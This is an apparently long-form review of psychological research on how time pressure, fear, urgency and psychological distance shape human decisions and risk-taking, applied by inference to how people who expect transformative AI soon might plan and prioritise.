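Fear can make people decide before they have considered all their options, even when they have plenty of time. In one experiment, 101 undergraduates worked on decision problems with no time limit, some of them under stress. The stressed students were more likely to answer before considering all the alternatives, and they scanned the alternatives less systematically. How students scanned was related to whether they answered correctly. Whether they could control the source of the stress made no difference.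 This may be the most relevant laboratory result for people worried about AI, because it tested the effect of a threat without a time limit.

### Settling too soon

A person can also look at everything and still give too much weight to what came first. Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, studied this in three experiments with 200 high-school students and 144 trainee teachers. They examined three errors: forming an impression of someone from the first things one hears, judging people by ethnic stereotype, and anchoring, which means keeping a numerical estimate too close to an initial figure. They expected time pressure to make all three worse because people in a hurry become less aware of other explanations. They expected the fear of being judged wrong to reduce the errors, and time pressure to matter most in people who had that fear.

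*The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* reports three more experiments, all on first impressions, that strongly confirmed the predictions. But they came from the same research group, so they are weaker support than an independent replication would be.

Kruglanski's group later built a broader theory around the "need for closure", the desire for a definite answer, whatever it is. *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996) says this need leads people to reach an answer as soon as possible and then hold on to it. Time pressure strengthens the need, as do noise and tiredness. In one of their experiments, psychology students played a manager hiring a new employee. Students who did the task straight after a final exam asked to see fewer pages about the candidate than those who did it around an ordinary class. Students who had to account for their judgement asked for more pages than those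 who didn't.

People who stop thinking about a problem early also tend to be more confident, because they have thought of fewer ways to be wrong. So a research team that settles on a plan in a hurry can't use its own certainty to judge whether it hurried too much. Anchoring may pose a similar danger for timelines themselves. Someone who first hears "2027" in a rushed week might stay too close to that date when better forecasts come along, although none of these experiments asked anybody to forecast AI.

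### Urgent work before important work

Urgency can also lead people to choose a less rewarding task. *The Mere Urgency Effect*, a 2018 paper by Meng Zhu, Yang Yang and Christopher Hsee, reports five experiments in which people chose between a task with a better payoff and a worse one that seemed about to expire. In one experiment, one task paid five chocolates and the other paid three. The offer of three closed within minutes and the offer of five stayed open for a day, but people had enough time to finish either task, so the early deadline was no reason to choose the smaller reward. About 13% of people chose it when both offers had the same deadline, and 31% chose it when it was about to expire.

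Some people have good reasons to do urgent tasks first, such as wanting their reward sooner or planning to do the important task afterwards. *The Mere Urgency Effect* reports that people still preferred the urgent task when the experimenters controlled for such reasons. According to the Press Herald, people who felt busier were more likely to pick the urgent task.

Most people in the chocolate experiment still chose the larger reward, and the stakes were tiny. The effect may also depend on the task. In another experiment, players earned points by ordering jobs that differed in deadline and value. Players who planned ahead came close to the best possible score. The others did worse because they gave too much priority to valuable jobs over urgent ones, the opposite of the mistake in the chocolate experiment.

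Long deadlines can also cause problems. *The Mere Deadline Effect* (Zhu et al., 2019) found that a longer deadline led people to infer that a goal was harder, even when the deadline's length had nothing to do with difficulty, and that this could hurt their pursuit of it. A fair test of whether short timelines cause bad priorities would therefore compare people who believe in them with people who think they have 30 years, rather than with perfect planners.

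### Leaders in a crisis

The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann proposed in 1977 that people decide best under moderate stress. When too little is at stake, they don't bother to search for options. Under moderate stress they become vigilant and look for alternatives, weigh the risks and take in unwelcome news. Under extreme stress they may panic, jump from one option to another and seize whichever seems likely to bring quick relief.

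Their theory depends partly on what people believe about time. People panic when they think a better option exists but there is too little time to find it. If they have lost hope of finding one, they put the decision off, pass it to somebody else or talk themselves into the least bad choice. If the theory is right, someone who wrongly believes time has run out will behave just like someone for whom it has.

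Evidence for the theory outside the laboratory is mixed. *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress* (Tait, 1986) surveyed executives at 263 medium-sized manufacturers that had recently opened or expanded plants, or were planning to. Only one of four measures of vigilance, the number of alternatives considered, rose and fell with stress as the theory predicts, and the relationship was weak. But opening a factory probably makes few executives panic, so the survey is a better test of the effects of moderate stress than of extreme stress.

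The political scientist Ole Holsti compared the summer of 1914 with the Cuban missile crisis. On 23 July 1914, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept an ultimatum, and within two weeks most of Europe's great powers were at war. Holsti analysed what the leaders wrote to one another and to their own officials, and found that they wrote more about the shortage of time as war came closer. They also came to believe that their own side had no choices left while their enemies still did, so each government waited for another to back down.

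In October 1962, John F. Kennedy and his advisers had six days between learning of the Soviet missiles in Cuba and announcing a naval blockade. They kept the discovery secret and spent the time arguing over the options. Several of them at first favoured an air strike, and some changed their minds.

The contrast between the Cuban missile crisis and 1914 fits the idea that time pressure makes leaders see fewer ways out, but two cases can't isolate the effect of time pressure. Kennedy faced one main opponent and knew that a mistake could bring nuclear war. The governments of 1914 faced several rivals, and much of their hurry came from the fear that those rivals would mobilise first.

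In 1987, Gregory Herek, Irving Janis and Paul Huth studied 19 international crises that American presidents had faced since the Second World War. They used historical accounts to score each decision process for seven faults, such as overlooking alternatives, ignoring the risks of the favoured plan and failing to prepare for setbacks. Outside experts rated how each crisis turned out. Crises with more faults in the decision process tended to end worse for American interests (a correlation of 0.64) and to increase international conflict more (0.62).

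These are large correlations for political history, but they are very uncertain because they come from only 19 cases. The true value of the 0.64 correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.85. An easy crisis may also allow both an orderly process and a good result, in which case the correlations would overstate the effect of the process.

David Welch challenged the scoring in 1989. Herek, Janis and Huth had treated the missile crisis as a model of good process, but Welch argued that newer evidence about the meetings showed several faults they had missed. They defended their scores the same year. Hindsight can bias any study of this kind, because historians know how a crisis ended when they write about it, and a group that avoided a war is likely to look more thoughtful. If that happened here, it explains part of the correlation. The study also didn't measure time pressure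 directly, so even a sound correlation would show only that the faults matter, not that haste causes them.

### When a quick decision is a good one

Experienced people often decide quickly and well. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) collects research on how people make decisions in real working conditions, and one chapter argues that classical decision theory is the wrong standard for judging most of those decisions. Gary Klein's best-known work was with fire commanders, who mostly told him that they hadn't chosen between options at a fire. In about four-fifths of 156 decisions, the commander had recognised the kind of fire, thought of one thing to do, imagined how it would go and done it.

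In the simulation by Payne and colleagues, it was better to glance at every option, whereas Klein's commanders often considered only one. These findings are compatible if years of experience have ruled out the poor options before the commander arrives. However, Klein relied on what commanders remembered, and he couldn't know how the same fires would have gone if the commanders had deliberated longer.

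Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his research on errors of intuition, to find out where they disagreed. In 2009 they concluded that a person's quick judgement deserves trust only when the situation contains regular patterns and the person has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. Firefighting mostly meets these conditions, unlike long-range political forecasting.

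Work on AI safety includes both kinds of decision. An engineer who has dealt with a hundred failed training runs can probably trust a sudden feeling that something is wrong with the next one. A director deciding whether the company should race a competitor to automate its research has never seen how such a race ends, but may be just as senior as the engineer and feel just as sure.

### From seconds to years

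Someone who thinks transformative AI is two years away has about 700 days, and that belief alone doesn't force them to open 17 boxes instead of 35. The narrowing that Payne and colleagues observed comes from a real time limit, so it carries over only when the belief leads people to impose real limits, as when a company cuts a month of testing to a week. Their results then apply to that week of testing, even if the forecast behind it covers years.

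A person can also choose to settle for weaker evidence, as in the drift-diffusion model, and keep doing so for years. That may be sensible if delay has become more harmful. But it may also become a habit, so that they apply the same low standard to the rare decision where a mistake would do far more harm than the delay.

People who settle on an answer early because of time pressure may keep it after the pressure ends, since people tend to stick with an answer once they have one. A researcher might choose a research agenda in one frantic week after a new model comes out, then defend it calmly for the next three years. This is a guess based on experiments in which both the pressure and the judgement were over within the session.

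The preference for urgent tasks seems the most likely to hold outside the experiments, since it only requires an opportunity that looks about to expire. These come up constantly in AI work, as model releases, government consultations and grant deadlines. Believing that everything will soon be too late could make more tasks look urgent, but it could also make people ask more often which tasks matter. We can't tell from the experiments which effect would be stronger.

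It is harder to imagine panic lasting for years, though long strain may wear people down in other ways. Fear disrupted the undergraduates' search for alternatives even without a deadline, but this was observed only during a single experiment. People may also get used to time pressure. The students who had 15 seconds per choice recovered their lost accuracy in less than an hour, and someone who has expected transformative AI "within three years" since 2023 has had much longer to adjust.

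## Does running out of time make people take more risks?

Forty years of experiments have given conflicting answers on whether time pressure makes people take more risks, which is a separate question from whether it makes them consider less information. In *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* (2024), Belli, Carrillat and colleagues pooled 213 results from 83 papers covering more than 65,000 people. Time pressure increased risk-taking in 38.5% of the results and reduced it in 61.5%.

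### Why people gamble over losses

Most people would rather have €10 for certain than a coin flip for €20. But if they have to lose money, many would rather flip a coin that might cost them €20 than lose €10 for certain. In each case, the two options have the same average outcome. This switch from avoiding risk to taking it is called the reflection effect, and it is part of prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed.

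In prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, usually what they have now. A gain of x feels worth x^γ and a loss of x feels like −λx^γ. Because γ is less than 1, each extra euro matters less than the one before, and because λ is more than 1, losses hurt more than equal gains please. If γ is 0.8, a certain €10 is worth 6.3 and a coin flip for €20 or nothing is worth only 5.5, so people take the certain money. For losses of the same size, both values are multiplied by −λ, so the coin flip hurts less than the certain loss and people gamble.

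Kahneman attributed this pattern to fast, intuitive thinking. If he was right, hurried people should show it more strongly, taking fewer risks over gains and more over losses.

### Experiments that disagree

*The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) tested that prediction on about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria. Everyone chose between a certain amount and a 50% chance of a larger one, with real money at stake. Some had to answer within seven seconds, and others had to wait 7 or 20 seconds before answering. As predicted, the hurried group gambled less over gains and more over losses. The effect on losses appeared in all four experiments, but the effect on gains was weaker and did not appear in the last one.

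In two experiments reported in *Tempus fugit*, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013) found that time pressure made people take fewer risks when facing losses but had no effect when they faced gains. In the first experiment (also described in their 2011 working paper of the same name), 176 Amsterdam students had either four seconds or a minute for each choice. The students faced the losses before they knew how much money they could win in a later round, so the losses probably felt real.

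Wegier and Spaniol (2015), in *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions from Description*, gave each of 40 students a personal time limit based on their speed in practice. The students gambled less over losses when hurried, a modest effect of about a third of a standard deviation. They gambled slightly more over gains, but that difference could have been chance.

The most striking results come from *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which changed only the wording of a choice given to students. A student might start with 60 yuan and choose between a gamble with a 25% chance of keeping it all and a certain outcome, described as either "keep 15 yuan" or "lose 45 yuan". The two descriptions mean the same thing, but students with one second to answer mostly took the certain option when it was worded as "keep"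 and mostly gambled when it was worded as "lose".

The table shows how often people chose to gamble, first without time pressure and then with it. The rates differ between experiments partly because the experiments used different gambles.

| | People | Time limit | Over gains | Over losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchler and colleagues | About 1,700 | 7 seconds | 67%, then 61% | 46%, then 53% |
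| Kocher and colleagues, first experiment | 176 | 4 seconds | 26%, then 28% | 53%, then 40% |
| Wegier and Spaniol, first experiment | 40 | Personal | 34%, then 40% | 38%, then 32% |
| Gong and colleagues, first experiment | 26 | 1 second | 36%, then 11% | 49%, then 85% |

I would put the least weight on the last row. The students played for points, and they were told to consider carefully in one condition and to be as quick as possible in the other. When Gong and colleagues ran a second experiment with 24 students, showing one option half a second before the other, time pressure no longer had a statistically significant effect on framing overall. The order of the options mattered more. Hurried students facing a loss gambled 71% of the time if they saw the gamble first and 53% if they saw the certain loss first. Some of the figures from the first experiment are also inconsistent. The figure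 for unhurried choices over losses is 49%, but a separate analysis by screen position gives 69% and 57%. Each position came up equally often, so those two figures should average 49%.

Lin and Jia (2023), in *Time Pressure Affects the Risk Preference and Outcome Evaluation*, used a task that doesn't fit the table, because every round could end in either a gain or a loss. Thirty-eight students chose 576 times between a box marked 10 and a box marked 50, then saw whether they had won or lost that amount. They chose the 50 more often with two seconds to decide than with three, and most often with one. This was a large effect, with the time limit accounting for 36% of the variation that remained after setting aside stable differences between students. But either choice was as likely to lead to a win as a loss, so choosing the 50 left a student no worse off on average. The students' brain responses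 to the results were weaker under the one-second limit, which might mean that losses made less of an impression on them.

### What might explain the conflict

The studies disagree partly because they compared hurried people with different groups. In their last experiment, Kirchler and colleagues added a group that could answer whenever they liked. When facing losses, this group gambled 45% of the time, the same as the hurried group, while people who had to wait 20 seconds gambled 40% of the time. The difference therefore came from the compulsory wait making people more careful, not from hurry making them bolder. A smaller conflict remains, because one team found that hurry had no effect on choices about losses and two found that it made people more cautious.

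The effect of time pressure also seems to depend on whether people read the odds or learn them by experience. In a second experiment, Wegier and Spaniol had 49 students discover the odds by sampling each option, and time pressure no longer changed how much risk they took. With about 25 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Belli and colleagues similarly found, across the whole literature, that time pressure pushed people towards caution more when they had read about the risk than when they had experienced it, and more when the outcome was a loss than a gain.

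Random error can also look like a taste for risk. In *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, Olschewski and Rieskamp had 43 people choose between pairs of gambles, with either 2 or 30 seconds for each pair. The share of riskier choices rose from 36% to 40% under time pressure, and in a second experiment with 60 people it rose from 34% to 38%. Random answers could produce such a rise, because they pull any rate towards 50%. If hurried people in the first experiment had answered 29% of the questions by flipping a coin and the rest as before, their share of riskier choices would also have risen from 36% to 40%.

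To tell these explanations apart, Olschewski and Rieskamp fitted a model with one number for how much a person dislikes uncertain payoffs and another for how reliably they pick the option they value more. Under time pressure, people chose less reliably, but their dislike of uncertainty hardly changed. The second experiment also included pairs in which one gamble was better whatever a person's attitude to risk. When the worse gamble was the riskier one, people chose it 3% of the time when they had plenty of time and 10% of the time when they were hurried. When the worse gamble was the safer one, the rate rose from 17% to 22%, so a taste for risk can't explain both increases.

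Random choices could explain the changes over gains in the first and third rows of the table, which both move towards 50%. They don't explain the change over losses in the experiment by Kocher and colleagues, where the rate fell from just above 50% to well below it. Kirchler and colleagues estimated error separately and still found a small difference in people's attitudes to risk. On their pooled estimates, people who had to wait would accept a sure loss of up to $4.42 to avoid a 50% chance of losing $10, while hurried people would accept up to $4.06.

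Deadlines also affect whose answers get counted. In *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects*, Kocher, Schindler and colleagues (2018) gave 379 people sets of choices with and without a tight time limit. Of those who were slower than average when they had plenty of time, 37% ran out of time under the tight limit, compared with 11% of the quicker half. The quicker half also more often went for a possible win and avoided a possible loss, even when the average payoff was worse. Dropping everyone who misses the deadline therefore leaves a group that reacts more strongly to possible wins and losses, even if time pressure changes nobody's preferences. Few people missed the deadline in the two largest experiments in the table, so this probably explains little of the conflict between them. It may be a bigger problem in an organisation where only people who meet a short deadline get a say.

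### When a deadline makes boldness correct

None of this means that someone who takes bigger risks under a deadline is making a mistake. Imagine a gambler who has 10 units, needs 20, and wins each even-money bet 60% of the time. With no limit on the number of rounds, the gambler should bet one unit at a time, because the favourable odds then have time to outweigh bad luck. The chance of reaching 20 before going broke is

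1 / (1 + (0.4/0.6)^10) = 98%

but it takes about 48 rounds on average. If only one round remains, a bet of one unit can't possibly reach 20, and the gambler should stake everything for a 60% chance. Even three rounds don't help much. The best plan then is to start with a bet of five, which raises the chance to just 65%.

The gambler's attitude to risk is the same in every case, and only the number of rounds changes. A gambler who wrongly believes that one round remains will therefore stake everything and cut the chance of success from 98% to 60%. The opposite mistake is worse, because a gambler who bets one unit in the belief that there is plenty of time, when only one round remains, has no chance of success.

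Suppose the gambler doesn't know whether this is the last round or the number of rounds is unlimited. Staking everything works 60% of the time either way. Betting one unit at a time works 98% of the time if the game goes on, but fails if this is the last round. The slower strategy is better until the probability that this is the last round passes 39%, so even a gambler who puts that probability at 25% should bet one unit at a time.

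### If disaster is the default

These experiments used small sums of money and time limits of seconds or minutes, and none were about AI, so applying their results to AI safety is inference. The results might apply best to people who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe unless something changes.

A pessimist about AI may see every option as a loss. Compared with the world today, a treaty that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 40% still leaves a terrible prospect. People tend to take more risks when they face losses (the reflection effect), so the pessimist might be tempted by a drastic plan that would either remove the danger or make it much worse. But if the same person takes catastrophe as the starting point, the treaty is a gain of ten percentage points that they wouldn't want to gamble away. Saqib and Chan, in *Time Pressure Reverses Risk Preferences*, propose that time pressure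 moves people towards the second view, because they come to think the most extreme outcome is more likely and measure everything else against it. If that is right, a shorter timeline could make a pessimist more careful.

The closest match in the laboratory may be three questions that Kocher and colleagues asked. In each, one option always lost money, while the other was worse on average but offered a chance of winning some. In one question, students chose between an option that lost either €11 or €14 and an option with a 15% chance of winning €8 and an 85% chance of losing €17. The second option was worse by €1.80 on average. In the other two questions, the chance of winning was 20% and 65%. Across all three, students with plenty of time chose the possible win 28% of the time, and hurried students chose it 47% of the time. Among students who were shown the average payoffs, those figures were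 10% and 41%. Yet hurried students avoided gambles in which the best outcome was losing nothing, so the chance of coming out ahead seems to have tempted them. By analogy, someone in a hurry might be too drawn to a plan with some chance of solving AI safety outright if every other plan would only make things somewhat less bad.

The analogy may not hold. Belli and colleagues found that an ambiguous time limit made people more cautious than an objective one, and the arrival of transformative AI is a highly ambiguous deadline. The students could also lose only their own money, and they always knew which option was safer. People who work on AI safety often disagree about which option is safer, such as whether a careful company takes more risk by stopping work on advanced AI or by continuing.

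A pessimist may also want to gamble for a reason unrelated to timelines. If the gambler wins only 40% of rounds, then however many rounds remain, betting one unit at a time succeeds less than 2% of the time and staking everything succeeds 40% of the time. Someone who thinks ordinary safety work is losing ground is in that position. A useful question for anyone who proposes a desperate measure is whether they would still propose it if they had 20 years. If they would, better forecasts won't change their mind, and the discussion should be about whether ordinary work is losing ground.

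## Does a danger that feels near get more serious attention?

A forecast of 2028 could affect people's judgement even when nobody is rushing them, because an event two years away feels closer than one twenty years away. Psychological distance is how far off something feels in time, space or likelihood, or in how different the people involved seem from oneself. A shorter AI timeline reduces at least the distances in time and likelihood, because it makes AI's arrival seem closer and an early arrival seem more probable.

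Psychologists have tested whether people think more practically about a danger that feels near, and whether they are readier to act on it. Most of this research was on topics other than AI, and neither idea has held up as well as its supporters hoped.

### Purposes from far away, practicalities close up

The first idea comes from construal-level theory, which Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope began testing in the 1990s. According to the theory, people picture distant events abstractly, by their purpose, and near ones concretely, by their practical steps. For example, they would think of a wedding next year as a celebration of two people's love, but the day before it they would think about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

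There is a sensible reason why minds might work this way. Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015) explain in *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* that abstract descriptions change less from one setting to another. "Play a CD" is useful advice only where people still have CDs, whereas "play some music" makes sense almost anywhere. Someone thinking about a distant time doesn't know the details, so the abstract version is safer to keep in mind.

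The theory also predicts that desirability, an abstract feature, matters more in choices about distant events, while feasibility, a concrete one, matters more in choices about near events. In a 2007 experiment, people said how willing they were to sign up for various promotional campaigns. When a campaign was unlikely to go ahead, which the theory treats as a form of distance, they became keener on the attractive offers and less keen on the convenient ones.

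Suppose two people are drafting a treaty to limit AI development, and one expects transformative AI in 2045 while the other expects it in 2028. If the theory is right, the first will spend more time on the treaty's aims, such as keeping humans in control and sharing the benefits fairly. The second will spend more time on practical questions, such as who will inspect the data centres and how many trained inspectors exist. The second person's plan could be better because it is easier to enforce, or worse if they settle for whatever is easiest to inspect and lose sight of what the inspections were meant to prevent. A company that has promised never to release a model without outside testing might likewise become less committed to that promise as the release date approaches and practical problems accumulate.

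Even if people with short timelines turn out to think more concretely, that wouldn't confirm the theory. Perfectly rational planners with different timelines would differ in the same way, because the near future is easier to predict.

The theory is also vague about the dates that matter here. Its best-known experiment compares tomorrow with next year, and on that scale 2028 and 2045 are both distant. Soderberg and colleagues found that the size of the gap between the dates being compared affected the results, but we can't infer from this what to expect when both dates are years away.

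### What happened when more people took the test

Liberman and Trope published that experiment in 1998. They asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 everyday things, either tomorrow or next year, and to choose between two descriptions of each. Locking a door, for instance, could be "putting a key in the lock" or, more abstractly, "securing the house". People who imagined next year chose the abstract description more often. The difference was 0.92 standard deviations, a very large effect for a psychology experiment.

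Soderberg and colleagues pooled 267 experiments from 106 papers and concluded that distance had a reliable, medium-sized effect on how abstractly people thought and on the judgements expected to result from that. For distance in time, the effect size for abstraction was about 0.50.

Most of the studies in the pooled result were small. With 32 people in two equal groups, a difference has to reach about 0.72 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If journals mostly publish significant results, published studies of that size will seem to show large effects even where the true effect is tiny. In a 2024 preprint, Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a method designed to correct for this bias and estimated that the effect of distance on abstraction was near zero. They also found that the studies reported significant results far more often than would be expected from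 studies of their size.

Their method averages over several statistical models, including one that assumes no effect. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that this can pull the estimate of a real effect towards zero twice, once through the method's starting assumptions about how big effects tend to be and again through the weight it gives to the no-effect model. This is a good reason not to read "near zero" as "zero", but it doesn't explain the surplus of successful studies. Collecting new data is the better remedy for a biased literature.

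In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026), 78 laboratories tested 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions, more than any earlier test. Each kind of distance had a separate experiment, and the one on time repeated the 1998 study with 2,941 people. Those who imagined tomorrow chose an average of 9.09 abstract descriptions out of 19, and those who imagined next year chose 9.41. The standardized difference, 0.08, is about an eleventh of the original. A randomly chosen person from the next-year group would have a more abstract score than one from the tomorrow group about 52% of the time, compared with 74% under the original estimate.

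Space and likelihood did no better, with effects of 0.04 and 0.03, neither distinguishable from zero. The likelihood result is directly relevant to AI timelines, since a shorter timeline is largely a change in probabilities. In that experiment, people imagined helping a friend who had either a 95% or a 5% chance of moving house, and the odds made almost no difference to how they described the work.

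Social distance seemed to have the opposite of the expected effect. People described the actions of someone similar to themselves more abstractly, by 0.27. This was because the abstract descriptions in the questionnaire tend to be more flattering ("securing the house" sounds better than using a key), and people favored flattering descriptions of those who resembled them. When Calderon and colleagues adjusted for this, the effect vanished, and the effect of time rose slightly, to 0.12.

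Calderon and colleagues chose famous studies to repeat where they could, which leaves open whether the rest of the literature is sounder. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a conference on improving psychological science, repeated 20 published studies chosen at random. It used two and a half times as many people as the originals, 6,513 in all. Nineteen of the studies failed to replicate. The average effect was a correlation below 0.10, or less than about 0.2 on the scale used above.

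### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the theory responded in a commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They objected that the multi-laboratory project included many inattentive participants and people who weren't reading in their native language, that some translations changed the meaning of the materials, and that the instructions meant to create distance were weak or confusing. They also reanalysed some of the data and ran a new replication, and in both they found that distance in time made people think more abstractly.

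There is evidence against some of these complaints. About 17% of the participants failed a question checking whether they understood the instructions, but dropping them left the effect of time at 0.08. Calderon and colleagues also found no sign that the effects differed by country, by language, or between people tested in a laboratory and online. If bad translations had hidden a large effect, it should still have shown up among the 2,559 Americans.

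The complaint about weak instructions is harder to dismiss. The participants were told to imagine doing things "tomorrow" or "next year", and it is easy to read those words without imagining anything. In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood had students identify the exact date they were to imagine, then spend a full minute thinking about what their life would be like. They excluded anyone who got the date wrong, and they had announced their analysis in advance. Among the remaining 485 students, those who imagined a day a year away chose an average of 13.9 abstract descriptions out of 25, compared with 12.6 for those who imagined the next day, an effect size of 0.28.

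Ledgerwood and her co-authors now think the 2015 pooled estimate was probably too high, which is more telling because she also helped produce it. They list an earlier unpublished study of 897 people, by Bar-Anan, in which the effect went in the opposite direction.

| Effect of distance in time on abstraction | People | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Liberman and Trope (1998) | 32 | 0.92 |
| Bar-Anan (2009, unpublished) | 897 | −0.18 |
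| Soderberg and colleagues, pooled | Many small studies | About 0.50 |
| Sánchez and colleagues | 485 | 0.28 |
| Calderon and colleagues | 2,941 | 0.08 |

The two sides still disagree about whether the effect of time is close to zero or just small, whether people have to imagine the date vividly for the effect to appear, and about the questionnaire. Calderon and colleagues used only one measure of abstraction, and they mention recent work suggesting that a modified version may detect larger effects. None of the recent large studies supports an effect close to the original 0.92.

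Even the largest of the careful estimates, an effect size of 0.28, would explain little about how people think about AI. The person thinking about the more distant date would still be the more concrete thinker about 42% of the time. If a particular research team has become absorbed in practical details, what it is working on is a better first explanation than its timelines.

The prediction about principles has weaker support. The theory implies that people judge a distant wrong by the moral rule it breaks and a near one by its circumstances, so they should condemn distant wrongs more harshly. Iris Žeželj and Biljana Jokić repeated experiments on this and got results that partly contradicted the originals. Eyal, Liberman and Trope acknowledged the lack of consistent effects of distance in time on moral judgement in their response, *Thinking of Why a Transgression Occurred May Draw Attention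 to Extenuating Circumstances*. As the title suggests, thinking about why somebody did something can also bring up excuses for it. This mechanism therefore gives little reason to expect short timelines to make people unprincipled.

### Feeling close is one thing and acting is another

None of this settles whether nearness motivates people, because a danger could feel more urgent without anyone picturing it more concretely.

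Most of the research on this concerns climate change, where campaigners have long suspected that people ignore the problem because it seems remote. In a British survey published in 2012, Alexa Spence and colleagues found that people to whom climate change felt closer were generally more concerned about it. But people who expected it to do serious harm in distant, poor countries were also more willing to act, so a danger can apparently matter to people because it is severe, even if it is far away. A survey also can't show whether closeness or concern came first, since people who care about a problem read more about it and may come to feel closer to it as a result.

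In the largest experiment, published in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action with 59,440 people in 63 countries. One approach, meant to reduce psychological distance, had people read about recent disasters in their own country and then write about how climate change was affecting their community. This strengthened belief in climate change by only 2.3%, but that was the largest effect on belief of the 11 approaches. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation was the most effective at increasing support for climate policies.

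The experiment also tested effort. People could search through tedious pages of numbers, and the researchers would have a real tree planted for each page they finished. None of the 11 approaches increased the number of trees, and several reduced it. People who had just written an essay may have felt they had already done enough, or may just have been tired.

A 2025 study by Jo Cutler and colleagues was more encouraging. About 3,000 people in six countries chose how much physical effort to make for a climate charity, and exercises that made climate change feel closer increased their willingness to make it. The studies asked for different kinds of effort. It isn't obvious which is more like preparing for AI, and a career in AI safety involves much more tedium than either.

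*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates feeling from opinion most clearly. The researchers built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own life in a possible future. In one experiment with 1,007 Americans, some participants wrote for about six minutes about facing a 14-month wait to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. In another, with 894 people, some wrote about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day. Other participants read a story written by experts, or used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

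| Effect of writing the personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, against irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against reading an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against irrelevant writing | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The two dangers came to feel closer by almost the same amount, but opinions about policy moved substantially only for satellites. The 0.10 could easily be due to chance. If closeness alone determined what people support, the numbers in the bottom half of the table should be much more similar.

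Ashkinaze and colleagues think the difference arose partly because satellite security divides Americans less than science funding does. They also increased the number of policy questions from two to seven between the experiments, so some of the difference may come from better measurement. Familiarity with the topic also seems to matter. Compared with reading an expert's story, the story shifted attitudes by 0.32 among people who knew little about science funding and by almost nothing among those who knew more. The pattern for satellites was similar but weaker. People who work on AI safety know their subject very well, so if the same holds for them, making the danger feel closer should change their views less than it changes the views of people unfamiliar with the subject.

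### Telling people when AI will arrive

Only one published experiment seems to have varied the arrival date of AI itself. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read similar warnings that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Each group was given a different date for this, either 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group read nothing about dates.

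Everyone then estimated when their own job and other people's jobs would be automated, and said how confident they were. They also rated how worried they were about losing their job and how much they supported policies such as a universal basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining.

Shorter timelines generally made no detectable difference, according to the abstract of *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025). People who read a warning that AI would take jobs were no more concerned about job loss when the date given was 2026 than when it was later. They were also no more in favour of a basic income, limiting automation or paying for retraining. When Menon and Zhang compared the three warned groups together with the fourth, unwarned group, they found that the warning had increased concern about unemployment but had not changed policy preferences.

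UC Merced's longer account, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), reports that when the warnings were considered one at a time, only the 2060 warning significantly increased people's worry about losing their job. Menon and Zhang suggest that readers may have found 2060 more believable than a claim that the upheaval was two years away. That is plausible, but comparing three groups with a fourth gives a more than one-in-ten chance that at least one difference will look significant by luck.

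With about 610 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations or more between two dates, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. The null result therefore suggests that a nearer date doesn't change public opinion much, though it could still have a small effect.

A more serious problem with applying the result to people who really do have short timelines is that the warnings hardly changed when people expected jobs to disappear. Participants who read that AI would arrive in 2026 mostly didn't come to believe it, so the experiment is much stronger evidence about the effect of hearing about a short timeline than about the effect of believing in one.

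Support for a policy is also an ambiguous measure of how seriously someone takes a danger. Retraining takes years, so someone convinced that their job would go in 2026 might be terrified and still see little point in funding a course that finishes in 2028. If some people became more worried and others concluded that it was too late, average support might not change. A survey about AI safety would have the same problem, since someone who thinks catastrophe is two years away has good reason to lose interest in a ten-year research programme.

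The respondents were also members of the public answering questions about unemployment. They had no power over the policies in question, and their answers didn't commit them to anything. Someone who runs a safety team and expects transformative AI within three years has thought about the matter for much longer, fears something worse than losing a job, and must make immediate decisions. They might respond more or less strongly to a nearer date than the public does.

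Claims about what AI will do seem to shift public opinion more easily than claims about when it will do it. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some of them read an invented political statement that warned that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. This raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64%. An optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6 points. Menon and Zhang surveyed different people and asked different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

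Battiston and colleagues also gave people the chance to sign a petition about AI. Almost 43% said they would sign, but only around 3% did. The pessimistic statement increased demand for intervention but did not make people noticeably more willing to sign. Survey answers may therefore overstate how seriously the public has started to treat AI.

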